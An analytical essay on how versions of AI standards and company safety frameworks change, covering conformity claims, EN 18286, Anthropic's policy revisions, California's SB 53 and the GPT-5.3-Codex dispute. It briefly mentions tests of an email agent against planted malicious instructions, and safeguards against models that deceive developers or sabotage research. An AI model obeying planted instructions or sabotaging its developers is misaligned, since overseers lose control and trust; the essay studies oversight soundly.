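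The same rule applies to forks, but often nobody is responsible for comparing the two texts. If a fork only adds clauses, whoever passes it also passes the original. The same is true of a reworded fork if a clause-by-clause comparison shows that each original clause has a counterpart that is at least as demanding. Otherwise, meeting one text doesn't prove conformity to the other, as with the hospitals' Clinic Agent Rules, which were a mixed change.

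When a system that conforms to version 1.1 of a standard also conforms to version 1.0, a laboratory's certificate for 1.1 still doesn't count as a certificate for 1.0. Permission to use a certification mark may also depend on the version, as it does for Kubernetes.

### Two releases, two versions and a fork

Suppose version 1.0 of an invented Mail Agent Standard requires an email agent to resist at least 95 of 100 malicious instructions planted in English messages. Version 1.1 adds the same test in Spanish. A group of insurers has forked version 1.0, keeping the English test and also requiring the agent to store a log of its actions for 90 days.

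In March, Northgate Testing examined release 4 of the Quill agent. The agent resisted 97 of the English instructions and 91 of the Spanish ones, and it kept its log for 30 days. In November, Northgate tested release 5 against version 1.1 of the standard. Release 5 resisted 96 English instructions and 95 Spanish ones, and Northgate didn't look at the log.

| Claim about | Meets version 1.0 | Meets version 1.1 | Meets the insurers' fork |
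|---|---|---|---|
| Release 4 | True: 97 in English | False: 91 in Spanish | False: the log lasts 30 days |
| Release 5 | True: it passed version 1.1, which is stricter | True: 96 in English and 95 in Spanish | Unsupported: nobody checked the log |

"Unsupported" means that nobody has the evidence to say whether the claim is true. Release 5 might well keep its log for 90 days, but the insurers shouldn't pay for that until someone has checked. They can't rely on the result for release 4, because the developer may have changed the log since then.

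Before November, every conformity claim about release 5 was unsupported, even for version 1.0. Release 4 had passed that version comfortably, but retraining a model can change how it responds to the same message. The claim "Quill meets the Mail Agent Standard" is worse than unsupported because it doesn't name a version, and release 4 meets version 1.0 but not version 1.1.

If Northgate had tested release 5 only against the fork and the release had passed, the developer could also have claimed conformity with version 1.0, because the fork contains all of version 1.0. A claim of conformity with version 1.1 would have been unsupported until somebody ran the Spanish test.

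### Dated and undated references

Contracts, laws and other standards also have to specify which version of a standard they cite. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", always means that edition. An undated one, such as "ISO/IEC 42001", means the latest edition with any amendments.

Dated and undated references both have drawbacks. A hospital whose contract cites version 1.0 of the Mail Agent Standard will keep accepting agents that Spanish messages can fool. If the contract cites the standard without a version, the Spanish test applies as soon as the issuing body publishes it, but a supplier can breach the contract overnight even though its product hasn't changed. The hospital would also have to accept any later loosening of the standard. Undated references therefore give the issuing body some control over contracts it has never seen.

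The draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, which are other documents that a reader must also apply in order to conform. It borrows many of its definitions and mostly cites the edition they come from, as in "ISO 9000:2015". But its definitions of harm and risk come from "prEN 18228:—", the future European standard on AI risk management. The dash stands for a missing date. That text was still a working draft, so readers had no published original to check the borrowed definitions against.

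When a standard gets a new version, issuing bodies and regulators often allow a transition period during which either version is acceptable. When the period ends, a claim to meet the old version can still be true, but it no longer benefits the company. In a notice on machinery safety, the UK government lists separately the standards that will lose their legal status on a set date. From that date, following them gives no presumption of conformity.

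The European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) does something similar for electrical equipment, listing standards that no longer give a presumption of conformity alongside those that still do. Keeping the old entries lets an inspector who finds a ten-year-old appliance check whether the standard it followed had legal effect at the time.

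The issuing body and the Commission can also withdraw the same standard at different times. If CEN and CENELEC published an EN 18286:2029, the 2026 edition would keep its presumption of conformity until the Commission removed its reference, and the new edition would have none until the Commission added it. If the new edition only tightened requirements, a company that adopted it early would keep the presumption, because it would still meet the 2026 text and could claim that edition by name. If the new edition tightened some requirements and loosened others, the company might have to follow both texts for a while.

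### "Any later version"

Open-source licences can allow for versions that don't exist yet. Many programmers release software under a numbered version of the GPL "or any later version". If the Free Software Foundation then publishes a new version, anyone who receives the program may choose between the old terms and the new ones. This avoids the IETF Trust's problem of having to track down old contributors. Authors can leave out "or any later version". Linux uses version 2 without it, so a new GPL doesn't change its terms.

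Vendrov and Kozak, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested copying this for AI. They imagined a licence that would let people use code and models only if they committed to certain safety practices, and that would also apply to anything built from that code or those models. Because many safety measures have probably not been invented yet, the licence might include a later-version clause. They also considered a stricter clause, under which the latest version would apply to everything released under any earlier one.

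These two clauses would work very differently. Suppose version 1 of the licence gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, version 2 gives them 5, and version 3 gives them 30:

- Under the GPL's wording, a developer may choose any of the three, so it has 30 days. The set of developers who comply is the union P(1) ∪ P(2) ∪ P(3), which can never shrink as new versions appear.
- Under the stricter clause, the limit is whatever the latest version sets, so it moves from 15 days to 5 and then to 30.
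- A third possible clause would make developers meet every version at once. This is the intersection P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ P(3), which keeps the limit at 5 days but also keeps every useless test that an earlier version required.

The GPL's wording is therefore a poor model for a safety rule. It suits software because the licence is meant to benefit the people who choose between versions. Under a safety licence, the developer would choose the version and other people would bear the risk.

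The stricter clause lets new safety measures reach old code, but companies would have to accept terms that nobody has written yet. Vendrov and Kozak thought it would probably harm adoption and enforcement, perhaps enough to make the clause impractical. One commenter pointed out that large companies already avoid GPL software and write their own replacements. Vendrov replied that most of the proposed safety terms would burden companies much less than the GPL does, but accepted that companies might not want to give a third party so much control over their future. Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad safety principles into terms clear enough for a lawyer to apply.

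The words "or any later version" are useless in a conformity claim. An author can permit people to use a work under terms that don't exist yet, because permission isn't a factual claim, but "release 5 meets version 1.1 or any later version" is one. Read literally, it is true if the release meets version 1.1, so the last four words add nothing. If it means that the release will also meet every later version, no assessor can check it, because the tests for those versions haven't been written. The claim would be safe only if the issuing body had promised never to tighten the standard, which would be a strange promise for a safety standard.

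A company can instead promise to meet each new version within, say, six months of publication. A buyer can put this promise in a contract and check it when each deadline arrives. The company might want the right to withdraw if a revision proves unworkable.

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

Europe now has two standards for managing AI whose names and subjects are easy to confuse.

| | EN 18286:2026 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
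|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones | Organisations that provide or use AI |
| What it requires | A quality management system, where "quality" means complying with the AI Act | A management system for developing, providing or using AI responsibly |
| What "risk" means | The probability and severity of harm | The effect of uncertainty |
| Choice of controls | The provider can't simply pick from a list | The organisation chooses, and justifies what it leaves out |
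| Presumption of conformity under the AI Act | Yes, since 14 October 2026, for quality management | No |

On 13 March 2026, CEN approved ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) "without any modification" as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, so a claim of conformity to either text holds for the other. The later year doesn't mean the requirements were revised, and the "EN" prefix has no legal effect under the AI Act.

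According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a published standard for listing in the Official Journal only if the text accurately reflects the law. EN 18286 passed this review, but 42001 never entered the process because the AI Office objected to it.

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. If it follows EN 18286:2026, an authority will presume that it meets Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. The authority can still act if it has evidence to the contrary, for example that staff ignore the written procedures. If the company has only a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the authority doesn't have to presume that it complies, so the company has to make its own case that it meets Article 17. It can offer its paperwork as evidence, and an annex to the draft of EN 18286 showed which parts of the two standards correspond.

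Following EN 18286 doesn't qualify a company for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Nobody has shown that either standard is at least as strict as the other on every point, so conforming to one doesn't establish conformity to the other.

The presumption is also narrower than "complies with the AI Act" suggests. The Act has separate requirements for risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft of EN 18286 required a provider to have a strategy for meeting all of these, but let the provider choose among harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards and its own technical solutions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reported that six companion standards for these requirements were still working drafts early in the year. For now, the company with the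 applicant-ranking tool can rely on a presumption for its quality management and may have to prove much of the rest itself, though the duties for hiring tools don't start until December 2027.

### Risk to whom

The two definitions of risk can lead to different decisions. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

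If the ranking tool wrongly rejects 40 qualified applicants because of their age, the employer may still fill all its vacancies on time, with little or no effect on its hiring target. The draft EN 18286 defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, so the rejections count as harm whether or not the employer notices them.

The difference is smaller in practice than the definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess an AI system's impact, including on the people it affects. An organisation that does this carefully would probably find the problem, but it has more freedom to decide what to do next. A buyer therefore learns much more from a 42001 certificate if the company also shows which controls it chose and why it left out the others.

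### What neither standard certifies

Both standards concern management systems, and neither certifies how a frontier model behaves. An auditor can check that a developer has a procedure for testing its models, that staff follow it and that somebody acts on the results. Even if all of this is true, the model could still help a determined user write malicious code, because the tests missed the problem or the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable. Good procedures make the developer more likely to find and fix such problems. The draft of EN 18286 had clauses on verification, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. But a buyer who wants to know how often the model can be misused needs test results for that model.

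The law also treats the model separately from products built on it. Nannini and colleagues explain that if a company builds a recruitment agent on another developer's general-purpose model, the agent and the model are regulated separately and have different duties. EN 18286 supports the duties for the agent. JRC notes that the Commission's request for standards left out the duties for general-purpose models, so a developer that only sells access to a model can't use EN 18286 to get a presumption of conformity with those duties.

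When the developer replaces release 4 with release 5, its claim to meet EN 18286 can remain true, because that claim is about how the company is managed. But a claim about how release 4 behaved is not reliable evidence of how release 5 behaves.

The AI Act does require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This rule is harder to apply to agents that adapt during use, since their behaviour can move away from what the assessor saw without a new release. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted. The provider of such an agent could have a quality management system that meets every clause of EN 18286 and still be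 unable to sell the agent lawfully in Europe once the high-risk rules apply.

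## Company safety frameworks that their authors can rewrite

An AI developer can change its own safety framework if it finds the framework inconvenient, because it both issues the framework and has to comply with it. A provider that wants to change EN 18286, by contrast, has to persuade CEN and CENELEC. Banning forks does nothing to protect a company's framework, since the company itself is the most likely to weaken it. Outsiders need a way to tell whether a revision fixed a mistake or removed a requirement the developer found inconvenient.

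Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides the most information about how its safety framework has changed. It first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It has kept all nine versions online, with notes on the changes.

### How Anthropic changes its policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and help choose its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

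Anthropic could therefore publish a change and rely on it the same day. ISO's members get twelve weeks to vote on a draft, and CEN and CENELEC open theirs to public comment, but Anthropic doesn't have to consult the public. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the meaning of an unclear clause can change without an entry in the log.

The Trust advises on changes but has no vote on them. Its wider power is also limited, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter writer's reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

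Anthropic (2026) links to every version of its safety framework on its updates page. It also provides a copy with the changes marked for version 2.2 and each version from 3.1 onwards, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites, where readers would need it most. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated the page, on 2 December.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind document their changes less fully. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025, listing the changes in an appendix. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, revised it in February and September 2025, and described the main changes in blog posts. These summaries cover only the changes each company chose to mention, so readers have to compare the full texts to find any others.

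Anthropic's log has the same weakness in places. The first version of its framework let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, that version 2.0 widened this exception to cover cases where another frontier developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes in version 2.0 omits this one.

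### Eight revisions

A framework restricts what a company may do, so P(S) here is the set of ways in which Anthropic could behave and still comply.

| Version | What became stricter | What became looser | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research; more internal review | Full testing every six months instead of three; less specific safeguards | Mixed |
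| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | The security standard covers fewer insiders | Loosening |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports and safety goals | No pledge to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards | Mixed |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing | Rules out the broader reading of the automated-research threshold | Disputable |
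| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing | Tightening |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons covers less destructive ones | It now requires a model that can replace scarce experts | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in its public risk reports | Fewer staff see the unredacted reports; a narrower automated-research threshold | Mixed |

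Version 3.3 shows why a short log entry isn't enough. Anthropic said it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 covers models that can replace the few specialists a project would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. The change may have excluded models that help a great deal but can't replace a specialist, and it added models that can replace those specialists for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19.

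Anthropic's October 2024 revision followed lapses that the company disclosed. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. It had also not designed its tests in one area to leave the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the old policy, and the new version dropped that figure. Anthropic argued that the short interval had forced teams to rush, and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. Both arguments are plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses. But each change also relaxed or removed a standard that the company had just failed to meet.

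### The insiders that ASL-3 left out

Earlier versions of the policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was meant for models that could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Its security standard set out which attackers Anthropic had to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic altered a footnote to that standard. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. After the change, the standard no longer covered, for example, a skilled engineer who had access to the model weights, knew how the company watched for theft, and planned to sell the weights to a criminal gang.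 On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the log. First, the weapons risk comes from many people using a model without its protections. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past those protections, is more likely to cause that than one of the few employees capable of stealing the model. Second, Anthropic's other concern at this level was that models doing AI research might sabotage the company's work, which could happen without any theft.

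The first reason is incomplete, because an insider who posted the weights online would give everyone an unprotected model permanently, whereas a company can usually repair a jailbreak. Anthropic could still be right that the overall risk hardly changes because so few employees could do this. But it cited no evidence it had gained since 31 March, when it published version 2.1 without changing the footnote.

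Holden Karnofsky led the later rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others assumed a lower bar, which he thinks Anthropic would probably meet even without its special limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Version 2.2 adopted the lower bar. The old text was probably ambiguous, but the company also probably couldn't have met the stricter reading by its launch date, so the change was convenient for it whether or not it was correct.

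Anthropic's updates page called this "a minor revision". Anyone who read in late May that Anthropic had put ASL-3 protections in place would have needed to know which version of the framework defined them, just as a buyer needs the version number in any conformity claim.

### Separating plans from recommendations

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

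Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following that list unilaterally. For models that could automate AI research, the second list includes security roughly strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic's own plans for that stage are security research projects, central logs of its AI development, better testing and public reports.

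Anthropic added two kinds of document in return. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company doesn't treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement. Its models had passed quick tests for biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies remained inconclusive, so the models had come close to the policy's thresholds without clearly crossing them. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't convince governments that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful developers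 carried on.

Karnofsky also wanted to remove pressure inside the company. Anthropic's own policy would have required a pause or slowdown if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop.

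Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's changes but became more positive on a closer reading. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for reckless competitors already made the old commitments conditional. In their account, the main change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start with strong ones and could weaken them if its rivals did less. They value the new reports and point out that none of the existing protections became weaker. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to drop promises without adding reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think it could have made more firm promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

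Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company or work there. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that early statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement. Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should have kept a bad rule purely because it had promised to. He credits it with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule, but thinks it should now describe its policies as intentions and stop using the word "commitment".

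These criticisms are compatible with much of what Karnofsky says. A company can be right to abandon a promise and still deserve less trust afterwards, and that loss of trust gives it a reason to keep its next promise.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done some of this work, but it no longer had to decide whether its models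 had crossed the lower threshold.

### Redefining the automated-research threshold

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the remaining threshold applied when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed of AI progress or only researchers' productivity. Productivity is easier to double, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Version 3.1 specified that the threshold refers to the speed of progress.

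The policy measures that speed as compound growth. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Version 3.4 then addressed the case where AI doubles the rate of progress only by keeping it from slowing. Suppose growth was ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since two years at threefold make ninefold, but this doesn't meet the threshold. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, which here means 81-fold a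 year. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic says the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a company whose AI tools only offset a slowdown may not be approaching that point. That is a good reason if runaway progress is the only worry, but the company in the example already depends on AI for research that its staff can no longer check.

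The new wording took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date covered by Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A result that close to the threshold could fall on either side of it under a slightly different definition.

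METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition, Anthropic's first report under the new policy, didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. It had warned in a filing eight days earlier that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company based its decision on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the amended filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors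 who read the amended filing learned of the decision before people who track the policy did.

The declaration is evidence against the most cynical explanation of the July change. A company that had redefined the threshold only to avoid meeting it would hardly have declared it met four months later. But by November, meeting it had much lighter consequences. Karnofsky expected a crossing at this level to require a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to carry out its own list of plans and get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. This fits both his argument that companies assess themselves more honestly when the consequences are lighter and the complaint that the threshold no longer stops anything.

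### Telling correction from convenience

A correction is a change that the company would have made even if the old rule had been no burden. Outsiders can only judge this indirectly, from when the company made the change, how it explained it, whether it gave advance notice, and who else had to agree.

Timing is the easiest to check and to misread. Loosening a rule just before it takes effect looks bad, as version 2.2 did. However, people often don't examine a clause until they have to apply it, so honest corrections will also cluster around launches and deadlines. It helps to ask whether the company could have given the same reason earlier. Anthropic could have made its argument about insiders in March 2025, but by 2026 it had learned something new about how hard its thresholds were to apply.

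Published reasons are more useful when they are specific enough to dispute. The entry for version 3.4 describes the exact case that the new wording excludes, so a critic can build an example like the one above and argue about it. The explanation for version 3.3 gives critics nothing specific to dispute. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of old safety goals, is a good model because it keeps each goal's original wording and target date beside the result. The company aimed to match its bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks by January 2027, and recorded that it did so in October 2026. Readers can see that it didn't quietly rewrite the goal. Anthropic also promises to try to avoid weakening these goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them", which is the right test, although the company applies it to itself.

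If Anthropic had been required to announce every loosening 30 days ahead, a change published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June, three weeks after the launch of Opus 4. The company would have had to meet the old standard, delay the launch or admit that it fell short. The public first saw version 3.0 when it was final, though some outsiders had commented privately on drafts, and Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussions of something similar in January 2025.

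Approval by someone outside the company is the strongest safeguard and the one Anthropic has least of. Its outside reviewers examine risk reports, not changes to the policy. A third party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but a company can follow its procedure for changing a rule and still change it for a bad reason. The Trust gained the power to request outside reviews in April 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust hadn't used this power for the August report and thought it should next time.

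Karnofsky mainly objects that such checks preserve bad rules along with good ones. Version 3.0 took him about a year, and he would like future changes to be somewhat easier. He wants critics to judge each change on its merits rather than assume that loosening is wrong. He has a point, since an overly strict rule can waste effort that would reduce more risk elsewhere. But delaying loosenings by a month, while allowing tightenings at once, would have added little to a year of drafting. Five of the eight revisions were mixed, so the company would also have to separate the loosenings from the tightenings in each. Otherwise, a less welcome change could pass because it was bundled with popular additions, such as disclosing redactions.

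### What a right to fork would add

Two of the best-known company documents on AI are open to forking. OpenAI released its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, under CC0, which OWASP also uses for the AI Exchange. Anthropic did the same with its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy carries no such licence, although critics may quote it, argue with it, or publish a rule that adopts version 3.4 with exceptions.

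Open licences do little to correct the companies' own conduct. When the WHATWG rewrote HTML, browser makers could switch to the new text, and doing so changed HTML in practice. A company's framework has only one user, the company itself. If a university group copied Claude's constitution and improved its section on honesty, the group and any other developer could train their own models on the new version. Claude wouldn't change unless Anthropic adopted the wording, because only Anthropic decides what to train Claude on. CC0 lets Anthropic adopt the wording without asking, but nothing obliges it to.

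If critics republished the Responsible Scaling Policy with the old pledge restored, Anthropic would have promised nothing new, since only its board can make promises on its behalf. Anthropic's cross-references also point to its own texts. Under version 3.4, it plans to search its development records for training methods that don't fit "the public Constitution". The reference doesn't specify a dated version, so when Anthropic edits the constitution, it also changes what the search checks for. A better constitution written by an outsider would not affect the search.

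A fork could still be useful as a fixed measure. A nonprofit could keep the insider clause as it stood before May 2025 and report each year whether Anthropic's security would meet it. Anthropic couldn't change that version, and the nonprofit could publish the comparison without the company's cooperation, though it would need access to the company's systems to make the comparison reliable. An altered version would bind a developer only if somebody with power over that developer adopted it, such as a large customer writing it into a contract or a legislature copying it into a statute. Laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 hold a developer to the framework it has published itself, not to anyone else's improvement on it.

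## Disputed wording and legal duties when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and made AI developers' safety frameworks partly enforceable. Whether a company broke the law can therefore depend on what a rule in its framework means or which version of the framework applied. Critics disagreed with OpenAI on such questions twice in the law's first seven months.

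### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law is aimed at "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large frontier developer must:

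- publish a framework for managing these risks, and comply with it;
- review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate;
- publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if it makes a "material modification";
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow the framework;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

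The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the risks of using its models internally, and the incorporation of national and international standards. The law doesn't prescribe a particular approach.

A company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or misleads people about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so a developer that ignores a rule for 30 days might have committed one violation or 30. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, Gallagher doubts that penalties of this size deter a company like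 OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion.

The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. This could excuse a company that misread its framework and announced that it had complied, but the exemption doesn't cover the failure to comply.

### Loosening a rule just before a release

Suppose a framework requires an outside laboratory to test every dangerous model before release. The company's directors drop the requirement on 1 March, the company releases an untested model on 2 March, and it publishes the new framework with a justification on 31 March. The company has met the 30-day deadline, but for most of that month its published framework contained a rule it no longer followed.

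The statute doesn't settle whether the company complied with its framework on 2 March. The company could argue that the new version was already in force, and a critic could reply that the law requires compliance with a published framework, so a version nobody could read doesn't count. The report due with the model makes the change harder to hide, because the company has to describe the steps it took to follow the framework and can't truthfully list an outside test. But a company can avoid the problem by publishing the looser version on the day it adopts it.

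SB 53 also doesn't define "material", set a standard for the justification or require companies to keep old versions online. It treats changes that tighten a framework the same as changes that loosen it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who summed up the duty as adopting a plan of your choice and being honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

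Some of this freedom makes sense, because waiting for the state to approve each change could delay corrections as much as a slow standards committee does.

### The EU's rules on updates

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Its rules on updating a framework are stricter than California's in most respects.

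| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after a model's release, and sooner if the developer has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that it isn't following it |
| After a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Give the AI Office the full text within five business days, with a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why |
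| What the public sees | The whole framework, apart from redactions | A summary, if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| Minimum content | A description of the company's approach to ten subjects | At least the state of the art |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | For breaking the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California and European texts differ most in the minimum content they require. In California, a company could delete most of its protections as long as it explained why. In Europe, the AI Office could object that what remained was below the state of the art, though assessors might disagree about what the state of the art is. The European code also requires the regular review to list any times the developer didn't follow its framework, and why. Neither text requires a developer to give notice before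 loosening its framework.

A signatory's framework must also state who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its risk management, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. This means the AI Office at least has someone to ask about a change.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

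OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests on hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications and attacks on simulated networks. The model succeeded in 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three types of test. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber capability was High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out.

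A High rating in cybersecurity calls for several protections, including safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, perhaps by deceiving its developer or sabotaging research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI's own report gave the allegation some support. The company monitored its internal use of Codex models only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

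In a note in the same part of the report, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for any internal use of a High cybersecurity model. The company said it had meant that the safeguards were needed when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework.

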